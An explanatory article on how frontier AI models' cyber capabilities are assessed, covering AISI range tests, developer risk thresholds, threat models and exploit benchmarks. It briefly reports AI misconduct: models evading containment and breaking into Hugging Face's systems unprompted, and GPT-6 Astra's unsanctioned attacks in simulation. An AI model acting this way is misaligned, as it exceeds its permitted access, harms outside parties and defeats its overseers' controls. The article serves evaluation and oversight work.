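# Technical cybersecurity assessments of frontier AI models: how they are made, and what outsiders can learn from them

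## What a cybersecurity assessment of an AI model is, and who reads it

A cybersecurity assessment of an AI model describes what the model could do in a cyberattack and how its developer or an outside tester found that out. Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time, publish these assessments at or before release, and outside bodies publish their own. The developers' assessments usually appear in a system card, which reports a model's capabilities, safety tests and safeguards. The practice drew wide attention in April 2026, when the US company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and kept it from general release, largely because of its skill in computer security. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra followed in September 2026.

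The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, often before launch, examined Mythos Preview. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes one of the tests, an attack on a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". The attack takes 32 steps, from first looking around to controlling the whole network, and AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview was the first model to reach the end, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

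In April 2026, supervisors at the European Central Bank (ECB) were gathering information about the model to question banks about their preparedness, as Insurance Journal (2026) reported from Reuters. From this result they could conclude, as AISI does, that the model can complete a long intrusion without a person guiding each step, at least on a small, weakly defended network to which someone has already given it access. A success rate of three in ten is not reassuring either, because five attempts would produce at least one success about 83% of the time if the attempts were independent and nobody noticed the failures.

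But this network had no defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm, so AISI could not say for sure whether the model would get into a well-defended system. The supervisor also learns nothing from the result about how a particular bank would fare, or about what an ordinary customer could get the model to do.

### The security terms

| Term | Meaning | Everyday comparison |
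|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | A flaw in software that lets someone make it do what its owner does not allow | A window latch that does not quite catch |
| Proof of concept | A demonstration that the flaw is real, often no more than a crash | Pushing the window until it swings open, with the owner watching |
| Exploit | A working method of using the vulnerability to gain access or control | A reliable way of climbing in through that window |
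| Zero-day | A vulnerability unknown to the software's makers when someone finds it | A fault in the latch that the manufacturer has never heard of |
| Attack chain | A series of steps, each of which makes the next one possible | In by the window, car keys from the hall table, away in the car |
| Capture-the-flag task (CTF) | A security puzzle: break into a prepared target and retrieve a hidden text | A lock-picking contest with a slip of paper inside the box |
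| Cyber range | A simulated computer network for trying a multi-step attack safely | A full-size model house for practice break-ins |

When a developer announces how many flaws a model has found, it matters whether those flaws can be turned into working exploits. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's technical post on the model, describes a 16-year-old memory flaw in FFmpeg, a very widely used video library. An attacker could use the flaw to crash the program, but Carlini and colleagues thought it would be hard to turn it into a working exploit. The model also found a memory flaw in software of the kind that keeps cloud customers' machines apart, but could not produce a working exploit for it. Both flaws count as vulnerabilities even though neither gave anyone control of a machine.

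CTFs and ranges differ in a similar way. A CTF tests one skill at a time. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on AISI's expert-level CTFs, which no model could complete before April 2025. But a real intrusion combines dozens of steps across several machines, so AISI built ranges to test models on such sequences.

The same skills serve defence and attack. A defender who wants to fix a flaw has to find it, then exploit it to be sure it is real, and an attacker starts the same way. Carlini and colleagues say that Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview specifically to break into software; the ability came with general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which also made the model better at fixing flaws. They compare it with fuzzers, programs that feed software random input until it crashes. People worried that fuzzers would help attackers, and they did, but fuzzers are now also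 a standard part of how open-source projects protect themselves.

Carlini and colleagues expect language models to go the same way in the end, after a transition that "may be tumultuous". This forecast comes from the model's own developer. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors the stability of the EU's financial system, is more pessimistic about the near term. Its *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026) argues that an attacker can use a flaw as soon as it is found, while a bank has to test the fix, keep its services running meanwhile, and often wait for a supplier.

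### Capability, propensity, safeguards and risk

People who read these assessments, and sometimes people who write them, run together four things that need different evidence.

Capability is what a model can do when someone tries to get the best from it. The range result measures capability, since AISI told the model to attack and gave it network access. AISI's *Incident Report* of August 2026 describes its usual test conditions as "deliberately permissive", with access to the open internet and some safety filters off. These conditions are suitable for measuring capability, but they poorly represent the product that a customer buys.

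Propensity is what a model tends to do. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes tests in which the model was told only to complete a cyber evaluation. In simulation, with its cyber filters off, Astra went on to unsanctioned attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models. A model with good propensities can still pose a serious risk if it is very capable. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview describes it as the best-aligned model the company has released, meaning roughly the one that behaves most reliably as Anthropic intends, and also as the one that likely poses the greatest alignment-related risk. Anthropic says this is because a more capable model does more harm on the rare occasions when it goes wrong, and because people give such a model more freedom and watch it less.

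The effect of safeguards is a difference between two measurements, one with the refusals, filters and access limits in place and one without. Anthropic ran its tests on the final version with safeguards unless the card states otherwise, and used a "helpful-only" version, which has none, for some of the others. Even "with safeguards" can mean different things for different users. Anthropic monitors for three classes of request:

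- prohibited uses, such as writing computer worms, where it expects almost no innocent requests;
- high-risk dual use, such as developing exploits;
- ordinary dual use, such as looking for vulnerabilities.

The monitoring blocked nothing for the vetted partners who received Mythos Preview. Anthropic plans to block the first class, and in many or most cases the second, in future general-release models with strong cyber capabilities. A test of the partners' version therefore does not show what a member of the public could get from a later model.

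Risk is the likelihood and severity of harm, given who has the model, what they want and how well their targets defend themselves. ESRB's *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system* (2026) records a judgement of this kind. The ESRB's General Board rated systemic cyber risk "severe" in June 2026, up from "elevated" in March. No test score could produce that rating alone, because it is about a financial system.

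The 3-in-10 result is evidence only of the model's capability. To estimate the risk to a particular bank, a supervisor also needs facts about the bank's unpatched systems, its old equipment and how quickly it responds to attacks. AISI does not have those facts, but the supervisor can demand them from the bank.

### The kinds of document

The cyber chapter takes up seven of the Mythos Preview card's roughly 245 pages and follows a fairly typical order. A short introduction states that the model finds zero-days in real software with minimal human steering, that in many cases it turns them into working proof-of-concept exploits, and that access is restricted as a result. The chapter then discusses mitigations and reports the results of Anthropic's own team on three tests: Cybench, a public set of CTFs; CyberGym, in which a model must reproduce known vulnerabilities in open-source projects; and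 an exploit-writing task on an old version of the Firefox browser. It closes with findings from unnamed outside testers.

The table of contents also shows that much of the cyber evidence is elsewhere. The release decision is in chapter 1. Chapter 4, on alignment, covers reckless actions by early versions of the model and its ability to evade safeguards. Malicious use of Anthropic's coding tool is in an appendix, next to attacks that hide instructions in material the model reads. Chapter 2 covers the tests that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires, which do not include cyber. According to a footnote, the decision to withhold the model did not stem from that policy. A reader who looked only at the formal capability thresholds would therefore miss the main reason for the restriction.

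The cyber chapter does not estimate how likely or how costly an attack would be, but it does include details that a reader can check against other documents. For example, Anthropic says the corporate network simulation that the model solved would take an expert "over 10 hours". AISI gives 20 hours for what appears to be the same simulation. Both figures can be true, but someone who read only the card would think the task was smaller.

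A technical post describes the method and individual findings. Carlini and colleagues published theirs for researchers and practitioners on the same day as the card. They had to leave out most of their findings because more than 99% of the vulnerabilities were still unpatched.

External evaluators write a third kind of document, such as AISI's post on Mythos Preview. Another example is NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which the British institute and its US counterpart produced jointly on a different developer's model. It reports success rates with error bars on an exploit-development benchmark.

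Outsiders do not see the fourth kind, the private briefing. CMS's *AI and Cyber Risk* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed, at the request of the governor of the Bank of England, to brief members of the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, on weaknesses that Mythos Preview had found in the financial system's cyber defences. Such a briefing can include detail that a public post has to omit, but people who were not there cannot check it.

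### The readers and their questions

Defenders, the people who run security in ordinary organisations, want to know what to change and how soon. In April, AISI recommended basics such as installing security updates promptly, controlling access strictly and keeping thorough logs. By December, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre was advising organisations to treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as outdated, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

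Software maintainers have a narrower concern, which is whether their code has a flaw and whether the report of it is genuine. Private bug reports that someone has checked help them with this, but benchmark scores do not. Anthropic hired contractors to check its reports, and their severity ratings matched the model's exactly in 89% of 198 reports they reviewed.

Sector supervisors oversee firms that may never get to try the model. Frank Elderson of the ECB told banks that "Lack of access is not an excuse for inaction", as reported in Politis' *ECB Urges Banks To Prepare for AI-Assisted Cyberattacks*. The ECB's main step came on 7 July 2026, when Buch (2026), who chairs its Supervisory Board, sent the letter *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* to the chief executives of the large banks it supervises. She asked each for an action plan by 31 October, with faster patching, better detection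 and checks on suppliers as the short-term priorities. She also postponed an annual questionnaire to free up staff. The letter contains no test score, and Buch describes the change as a long-term shift rather than a risk tied to any single tool. That seems a sound use of the evidence, because a supervisor can ask for faster patching without knowing whether the true success rate is 30% or 60%.

Other authorities relied more heavily on the tests. The ESRB calls AISI's range an "official benchmark" and says in its introduction that the latest models can complete all the steps, but doesn't give the share of attempts in which they do. In May the Bank of England, the Treasury and the FCA, which regulates the conduct of UK financial firms, told firms that current frontier models already exceed "what a skilled practitioner could achieve". That claim is broader than the one AISI made in April, when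 the model it tested failed a second range that simulates industrial equipment.

AI regulators ask whether the developer has met its duties. In the EU, these include technical documentation for the most capable general-purpose models, according to *Toward a consistent and risk-based approach for ICT risks* (2026), a statement by the EU's financial supervisory authorities (ESAs). Legislators and ministers want to know whether existing rules are enough and whom to warn. Two British ministers told businesses in an open letter that AISI had found Mythos Preview "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any model the institute had tested before, Canepa reported for Reuters.

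The public's question is close to the title of Hulick's (2026) Science News article, *How big a cybersecurity threat are the latest AI models, really?* That question is about risk, but the public usually hears a capability result, with the most striking number first. When AISI announced in December 2026 that GPT-6.2 Astra had solved its hardest range, The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) gave the time as just over five hours. That was the fastest of twelve runs, and the median was about fifteen hours.

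### From two paragraphs to several documents

Cybersecurity assessments of AI models are a young genre. The cyber section of OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (August 2024) consisted of two short paragraphs and a rating. OpenAI gave the model 172 capture-the-flag tasks, with ten attempts at each and up to 30 rounds of tool use per attempt. The model solved 19% of the high-school tasks, none of the college ones and 1% of the professional ones, and OpenAI rated it "Low". A reader can tell from this what OpenAI tested and how hard it tried. The section also conflates capability with risk, because "Low" was a risk rating but the evidence for it was how many puzzles the model could solve.

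In 2025 the conclusions were still reassuring and short. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* reported that neither model reached the "High" threshold for cybersecurity in the company's revised policy. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* says in one sentence that third-party testing put the model's end-to-end attack abilities below those of a human professional.

That changed within months. In March 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) announced the company's first general-purpose model with safeguards for "High" cyber capability. Mythos Preview followed in April, accompanied by a chapter, a long technical post and a government evaluation. It was the first model for which Anthropic published a card without putting it on general sale. AISI's publications changed too. AISI had begun in 2023 by questioning models in chat, then moved on to CTFs and later to ranges. By September 2026 it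 was reporting on Astra's propensities as well as its skills.

AISI's December report covers a cyber range with hardened defences, which GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved in every run they completed. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), AISI devoted much of the report to caveats. The models' safeguards were off, no human defenders were watching, and a misconfigured router had given the models an easier start than AISI intended.

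## Deciding which attacks would count as a serious risk

Before testing an AI model, the assessor has to decide which attacks are worth worrying about. The assessor records this decision in a threat model, which lists the attacker, the target, the steps of the attack, the resulting harm, and the step at which an AI model would change the outcome. Without that last item, the assessor can easily end up testing a skill that attackers already have plenty of.

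### Building a threat model

Developers typically start from the worst outcomes and work backwards, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). The Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Developers can take these outcomes from past attacks, such as NotPetya, the destructive malware that spread around the world in 2017, or from surveys and workshops with security experts. The assessor then writes a scenario detailed enough for someone to dispute, specifying who attacks, what skills and tools they have, what kind of flaw they exploit, what stages the attack goes through, and how much harm it does to the victims. For the stages, developers often use existing schemes, such as the Cyber Kill Chain, which divides an attack into a fixed sequence, or MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue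 of known attacker techniques.

Next the assessor looks for bottlenecks, the stages at which attackers of this kind usually fail or run short of skilled people. A model that helps only at stages where they already succeed changes little. The Frontier Model Forum suggests linking each threat model to a test of the relevant ability. This is good advice, but the Forum's example, SWE-bench Verified, tests fixing bugs in ordinary code, which is very different from breaking into a network.

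### A worked example: ransomware against mid-sized firms

Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that the attackers can demand payment for restoring them. Suppose a criminal group with two skilled members targets firms that have a few hundred employees and small IT departments. The harm is lost business, ransom payments and leaked customer data.

| Stage | Difficulty for the group today | What a model might change |
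|---|---|---|
| Getting in | Moderate, since stolen passwords are for sale | More firms within reach |
| Exploring the network and gaining control | High: hours of skilled work for each firm | The same work with no skilled person |
| Stealing data and disabling backups | Moderate | Some time saved |
| Encrypting files | Low, since the group can rent the software | Very little |
| Negotiating and collecting payment | Moderate | Some time saved, but moving the money is no easier |

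The ratings in the middle column are assumptions. A real assessor would have to support them with records of actual intrusions, such as the security firm Mandiant's M-Trends reports.

If they are right, the second stage is the bottleneck, and a rough calculation shows why that matters. Expected harm is the number of attempts, times the chance that each succeeds, times the loss per success. Suppose each skilled member needs 20 hours per firm, which is AISI's estimate for its simulated company network, and succeeds half the time. In a 40-hour week, the two members attack four firms and take control of two on average. A model that succeeds only one time in ten but attacks 100 firms in the same week takes control of ten on average, which is five times the harm if the loss per firm is the same.

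A cyber range is the right test for this threat model, and skill at finding zero-days matters much less. But AISI's range starts after the break-in, so it gives no evidence about whether a model can break in. Each of the 100 attacks would need its own way in, and finding these might become the new bottleneck. Ninety failed attempts a week would also alert many defenders.

### Uplift and autonomy

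In the example, the model works alone, and the harm grows because there are more attempts. The other route to harm is uplift, where the model coaches people who could not have carried out the attack themselves, so more groups can try and each is more likely to succeed. Uplift claims also need different evidence, a comparison between people with the model and people without it.

The Frontier Model Forum reports that its members' policies have converged on these two routes. Most include some form of threshold for helping non-experts carry out sophisticated attacks, and another for attacks that a model completes from start to finish without human intervention. Nearly all treat the discovery of zero-days as a major marker, and several count only attacks on well-protected targets.

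Members describe the uplift that would worry them as "significant", "meaningful" or "material", but they have no common definition of these words. They also have not settled whether a little help to thousands of novices counts the same as a lot of help to one group, or how much evidence they need to declare that a threshold has been crossed.

Definitions of serious risk mostly leave out expert attackers. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that state-backed groups may gain less from AI tools at first and may heed international norms more, but concedes that they could do the greatest harm. These seem weak reasons for leaving them out. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of OpenAI's policy, raises the related worry that models may enormously boost human attackers well before they automate anything. A threshold based on automation would miss that period.

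An AI model may also attack without a human directing it. In July 2026, OpenAI's models got around the controls meant to contain them during a cyber evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI acknowledges in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that nobody had told the models to target Hugging Face. OpenAI now plans for both malicious users and unauthorised actions by a model. For the second, the assessor has to treat the model as the attacker and needs evidence about what it tends to do as well as what it can do.

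### The thresholds side by side

Developers could base their thresholds on computing power, which is the easiest thing to measure, but more of it does not always mean more danger. People care about the likelihood and severity of harm, but nobody can estimate them reliably. Most developers have settled on capability as a compromise, while Meta describes outcomes. The table condenses the wording that the Frontier Model Forum collected in February 2026.

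| Developer and level | What the model must make possible | Main route |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | "Material uplift", beyond public tools, that lets a moderately skilled person discover valuable new vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation | Uplift |
| Google DeepMind, Cyber uplift level 1 | Enough uplift with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" | Uplift |
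| Meta, Cyber 1 | Automated takeover, from start to finish, of a company-sized network that follows best security practice | Autonomy |
| Meta, Cyber 2 | Automated discovery and reliable exploitation of critical zero-days in popular, well-secured software before defenders can patch them | Autonomy |
| Meta, Cyber 3 | "Widespread economic damage" through large-scale fraud and scams | Either |
| Microsoft, High | "Meaningful uplift" for low-to-medium skilled people in highly disruptive or destructive attacks | Uplift |
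| Microsoft, Critical | Meaningful uplift for low-skilled people in exploiting major vulnerabilities, or novel, effective attacks on hardened targets by well-resourced experts | Uplift |
| OpenAI, High | Removal of "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by automating attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" or the exploitation of useful vulnerabilities | Autonomy |
| OpenAI, Critical | Working zero-day exploits in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or novel attacks on hardened targets from a general goal | Autonomy |

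Microsoft also defines Low and Medium levels. Its Critical level is the only one here that mentions expert attackers. OpenAI was still using its Critical wording in November 2026, when it gave that rating to GPT-6 Cyber, a model built for security work (The Insider, *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber*).

The ransomware example shows that four developers could agree on every test result for the same model and still disagree about whether it had crossed a serious-risk threshold. A model might be able to run the middle of the group's attack unaided, but only against poorly defended firms. It would not reach Meta's Cyber 1, which gives a fully patched network with multi-factor login as its example. It would not reach Amazon's threshold either, because the group doesn't need new vulnerabilities. OpenAI's phrase about bottlenecks fits the case almost exactly, but the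 first example after it concerns "reasonably hardened" targets. Whether the model would reach Google DeepMind's threshold depends on what "severe" means.

### Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold

Anthropic also had an entry in the February list, for models that significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive attacks. Eleven days after the list's date, Anthropic replaced its entire policy. Version 3.1 of the policy was in force when the company announced Mythos Preview, according to its published version history. The policy was not the reason Anthropic withheld the model, according to the model's card.

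Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, has four thresholds, none of which concerns cyberattacks. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one for known types and one for novel types. The third concerns misaligned systems with enough access to commit sabotage. The fourth concerns the automation of research in key fields, though for now Anthropic tests only for the automation of AI research.

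The policy covers "catastrophic" risks, by which Anthropic means harms on the scale of existential threats or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". An attack that stopped payments across several countries might qualify, but ransomware against mid-sized firms clearly would not. Anthropic's periodic risk reports must cover at least the four listed threats, so the company can include cyber risks in the reports but has not promised to.

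Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview anyway, which is some evidence that a developer can restrict a model without a written threshold. But outsiders could not have predicted the decision from the policy, and the policy would not require Anthropic to make the same decision again.

Anthropic's access rules come closer to a cyber threat model. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes three tiers for approved security professionals. Automatic blocks still stop professional penetration testers, who are in the middle tier, from deploying ransomware or testing high-risk safety systems. Only a small group, which Anthropic reviews together with the US government, may test power grids, flight systems or the networks that carry transfers between banks. Anthropic chose these systems because disrupting them could affect lives or markets.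 The rules set out who may use a model for what, but not the level of ability at which Anthropic would keep a model back.

### What would settle "Critical"

OpenAI's highest level matters more than the others because OpenAI has used it, first for Astra and then for GPT-6 Cyber. *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two conditions, either of which is enough. Under the first, the model works "without human intervention" to turn flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" into "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels". Under the second, it plans and carries out novel attacks on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

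Testers can check whether an exploit is "functional" by running it against the current version of the software and seeing whether it gives them control. The phrase about severity is less clear. Taken literally, it requires minor exploits as well as major ones, though OpenAI presumably means that the model can produce even the most severe ones.

The word "many" refers to the number of systems, not the number of flaws. An assessor could define it before the test by listing, say, 20 systems, including browsers, operating systems, network equipment and industrial controllers, and fixing the number in which the model had to succeed. OpenAI's post contains no such list or number. It describes evidence from browsers, including the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, and one operating system. The totals for GPT-6 Cyber were much larger, but they came from two pieces of software. CNA's *OpenAI launches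 GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in Firefox and working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. A reader might reasonably accept fewer systems if each runs on millions of machines, but that is a judgement that testing can't settle.

Judging whether a target was "hardened" would require a published description of it, covering how fully it was patched, which protections were on, and whether anybody was monitoring it. Running the same attack at several levels of protection would also help, but it would not settle which level counts as hardened. The Frontier Model Forum finds little agreement even on what "best practice" in security means, and OpenAI separates High from Critical partly by the word "reasonably". According to Atom Heart Magazine's *OpenAI lancia GPT-6 Cyber*, a minor outlet's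 account of that model's system card, GPT-6 Cyber failed against the fully hardened targets in one set of challenges. If that is right, OpenAI gave its top rating to a model that could not break into the best-protected targets in that set. That would be consistent with the definition, which does not state how well protected a "hardened" target must be.

OpenAI's post describes the threshold both as work done "without human intervention" and as work done "without a person guiding each step", which is a weaker condition. A person could choose the target, restart a stuck attempt and throw away dead ends without guiding each step. An assessor could show which condition was met by logging everything people did between the first instruction and the working exploit, and publishing the log or at least the number of actions. Someone would still have to decide whether setting up the tools beforehand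 counts as intervention. OpenAI calls its browser and operating-system assessments "expert-led" but does not explain in the post what the experts contributed.

The second condition adds the word "novel", but there is no agreed way to measure novelty. A model that completes a cyber range by the route the range's designers planned has shown endurance and skill, but little novelty. Independent specialists could compare the model's plan with known attacks, but they might well disagree about whether it is novel.

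The definition also leaves the word "can" vague, because it sets no success rate, number of attempts or budget. The word covers both a model that builds an exploit once in a thousand expensive attempts and one that succeeds every time.

### Who should set the thresholds, and how firmly

The main argument for fixing thresholds in advance is that a developer who waits for the results can always draw the line just above them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) adds that an explicit limit makes later weakening visible. Even a loosely worded threshold can have an effect. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, and it paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter security controls (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). The definition it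 applied had been public for at least six months. Without it, the company would have had to debate from scratch, with a release approaching, whether the results were alarming.

Critics object that the thresholds are vague and that each company writes its own. Stelling and colleagues graded twelve developers' safety frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, often because it left words such as "severe" undefined. A company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would still score only 54% overall, and 39% on analysing and evaluating risk.

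These grades assess companies' written policies, not their behaviour, and the study acknowledges that the scoring involves judgement. They also predate Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its policy, so its first place applies only to the old version. Still, the finding that thresholds are vague is consistent with what happens when one tries to apply the definitions to a concrete case.

The Michael Dukakis Institute points out that "Critical" is OpenAI's own threshold on OpenAI's own scale, "assessed by OpenAI". It also grants that OpenAI's disclosure was unusually good and included facts against its own interest. Outsiders also cannot easily tell how independent a company's internal assessors are. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI disputes this.

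Developers reply that attack and defence change too quickly for fixed numbers. In October 2024, Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance. It argued that such tests could miss new risks or raise the alarm too early, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve each one beforehand. It has revised its definition of automated AI research twice since February 2026 and admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". OpenAI reached a similar view of its own policy after the Hugging Face incident. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) calls for a broader approach than the current framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that a rewrite is under way.

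The reply is convincing for particular tests. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of building exploits from known flaws, and OpenAI suspected that some of the material was in the model's training data, so it built a replacement from 20 newer flaws. A threshold tied to the old score would have been nearly useless. But the speed of change does not explain why a developer cannot state, before each round of testing, how many systems it will count as "many" and what protections they will have. It could revise both for the next model and explain why.

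Anthropic and OpenAI are closer to their critics than one might expect on who should set the risk thresholds. Anthropic writes that it would probably be best for third parties to judge whether a developer's safety arguments are adequate. It will not commit to following all its recommendations for the industry alone, because it fears that less careful competitors would then set the pace of development. OpenAI's leaders proposed on 1 December 2026 that shared safety standards include capability limits, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). They did not specify how to enforce the limits or what role governments would play.

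They favour basing a limit on perplexity, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the values are hard to compare between laboratories and do not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's published figures, because they come from its internal code. Perplexity is also a general measure, so a limit based on it would still need a separate test of what the model can do in a cyberattack.

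## Choosing benchmark tasks, from security puzzles to working exploits

After using a threat model to choose which step of an attack to test, assessors usually start with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks and marking rules that lets them compare many models. Cyber benchmarks range from small puzzles to attacks on the software inside everyday web browsers. They differ in how much help the model gets at the start and what it has to produce. Readers can conclude very little from a score without knowing both.

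### Security puzzles

*Cybench* (2024), from a team at Stanford University, is a public set of 40 professional-level CTFs taken from four competitions. Marking simply compares a model's answer with the hidden text. Many of the tasks were too hard for the eight models the team tried, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The team therefore also divided each task into smaller steps to see how far a model got before it failed.

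By April 2026 the Cybench set was too easy. Anthropic ran 35 of the tasks, leaving out five because of limits in its infrastructure, and Mythos Preview solved each one in all ten attempts. Anthropic had also found that its grading had rejected some correct answers, so some of its earlier Cybench figures may be too low.

Luck can't plausibly explain 350 successes in 350 attempts, so a reader can conclude that the model reliably has the skills these puzzles require. But each puzzle has a solution by design, usually in a small target, while real software is much larger and may have no usable flaw where the attacker is looking. A low score is more informative, because a model that fails professional-level puzzles, given proper tools and enough attempts, is unlikely to break into well-protected software. Cybench is still useful for screening weaker models, even though Anthropic no longer considers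 it informative about the strongest ones.

### Reproducing known flaws

*CyberGym* (2025) tests models on 1,507 past vulnerabilities from 188 open-source projects. In the standard setting, the model gets a description of the flaw and the unrepaired source code, and must write an input that triggers the flaw. The marking program runs this input on the unrepaired and repaired versions, and the model passes if only the unrepaired one crashes.

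Anthropic gave each model one attempt per task. Mythos Preview scored 0.83, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.67 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.65. A high score is good evidence that a model can navigate a large, unfamiliar codebase and turn a written bug report into a demonstration of the bug, which is useful to both maintainers and attackers. It is weak evidence that the model can find flaws by itself, because each task includes a description of the flaw.

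Even the narrower conclusion needs some correction. Ding and Wu (2026), in *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*, audited all 1,507 tasks and found that the materials for 338 of them (22.4%) were inconsistent. In 110 tasks, the description and the repair concerned a different flaw from the one that caused the recorded crash. In another 205, the "repaired" version still contained a flaw that matched the description, so a model could do what the description asked and still fail because it crashed both versions.

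Ding and Wu then examined the answers of GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. It passed 85.3% of the tasks by the official rule, but only 78.8% when they also required evidence that its input had triggered the intended flaw. In a task on the HarfBuzz library, for example, the model triggered an unrelated flaw and passed because the newer version happened to fix that one too. The official rule also wrongly failed 20 inputs that triggered the intended flaw, because both versions crashed. An AI model made many of these judgements, which Ding and Wu say still need independent validation.

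A correction of six or seven points probably would not close the 16-point gap between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, unless Mythos Preview hit the wrong flaw much more often than Opus 4.6 did. It is easily large enough to erase the two-point gap between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3. That comparison means little anyway, because GLM-5.3 ran at its highest reasoning setting, while Anthropic turned off Mythos Preview's built-in reasoning and gave it a separate tool for thinking between steps.

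*CyberGym-E2E* (2026), a successor with 920 tasks, tests more steps by requiring the model to find the flaw, trigger it and then repair it. The projects have a median of about 613,000 lines of code.

### Why a crash is weaker evidence than control

A crash typically shows that an input made a program read or write memory in the wrong place. An attacker who can only crash the program can cause an outage at most. Many flaws never let an attacker take control, which requires keeping the program running, choosing what it reads and writes, and getting past defences that hide memory addresses or isolate part of the memory.

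CyberGym cannot measure that further work. Its programs contain error detectors that halt them at the first memory violation, about where exploitation would begin. Researchers who later turned many of the same flaws into an exploitation benchmark had to rebuild the programs without the detectors.

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) measures how far AI models get from crashing a program towards controlling it. It uses 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome, Edge and many other programs, with V8's normal defences left on. For each flaw, the model gets the source code, a short description and the official fix, but no input that triggers the flaw. It has 300 turns, each with one round of thinking and one use of a tool. Lee and Brumley check for 16 capabilities, grouped into five tiers. The table gives the number of flaws, out of 41, on which a model reached each stage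 at least once in three attempts.

| Stage | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 5: run the faulty code | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| Tier 4: trigger the flaw, for example with a crash | 37 | 27 | 24 |
| Tier 3: gain some control over memory inside V8's sandbox, a walled-off area | 35 | 13 | 12 |
| Tier 2: learn hidden addresses, or read or write memory outside the sandbox | 21 | 2 | 0 |
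| Tier 1: redirect the program | 18 | 1 | 0 |
| Tier 1: run code of the attacker's choice | 18 | 0 | 0 |

If the test ended once a model caused a crash, Mythos Preview would look about a third better than GPT-5.5. At the highest level, Mythos Preview succeeds on 18 flaws, while GPT-5.5 succeeds on none, or on one when it uses OpenAI's own coding tool.

A program marks the answers, with no judgment by a person or an AI model. To test whether a model can read memory, for instance, the program puts a new random number there, which the model must report. The test is run three times with the memory rearranged, and all three answers must be right. In the main runs, 429 submissions contained a fixed memory address that the model had guessed or had seen earlier, and none earned credit for it.

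A model with a high score can build a working exploit for a known flaw in well-defended software. This is a serious ability because many people install updates late, and attackers can study the patch in the meantime. In one case, Mythos Preview carried out a plan that Lee had discussed with the developer of an earlier exploit and dismissed as too complex, which suggests that the model was doing more than copying published work.

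But the official repair shows which lines were faulty, so the score is not evidence that the model could find the flaw itself. Running code inside V8 also does not give an attacker control of the computer. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's post on these benchmarks, compares it to taking over one browser tab. Lee and Brumley did not test whether the exploits would work on versions of V8 the attacker had not seen, or get past a victim's security software. They warn against treating the scores as success rates for real attacks.

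### Exploits across many kinds of software

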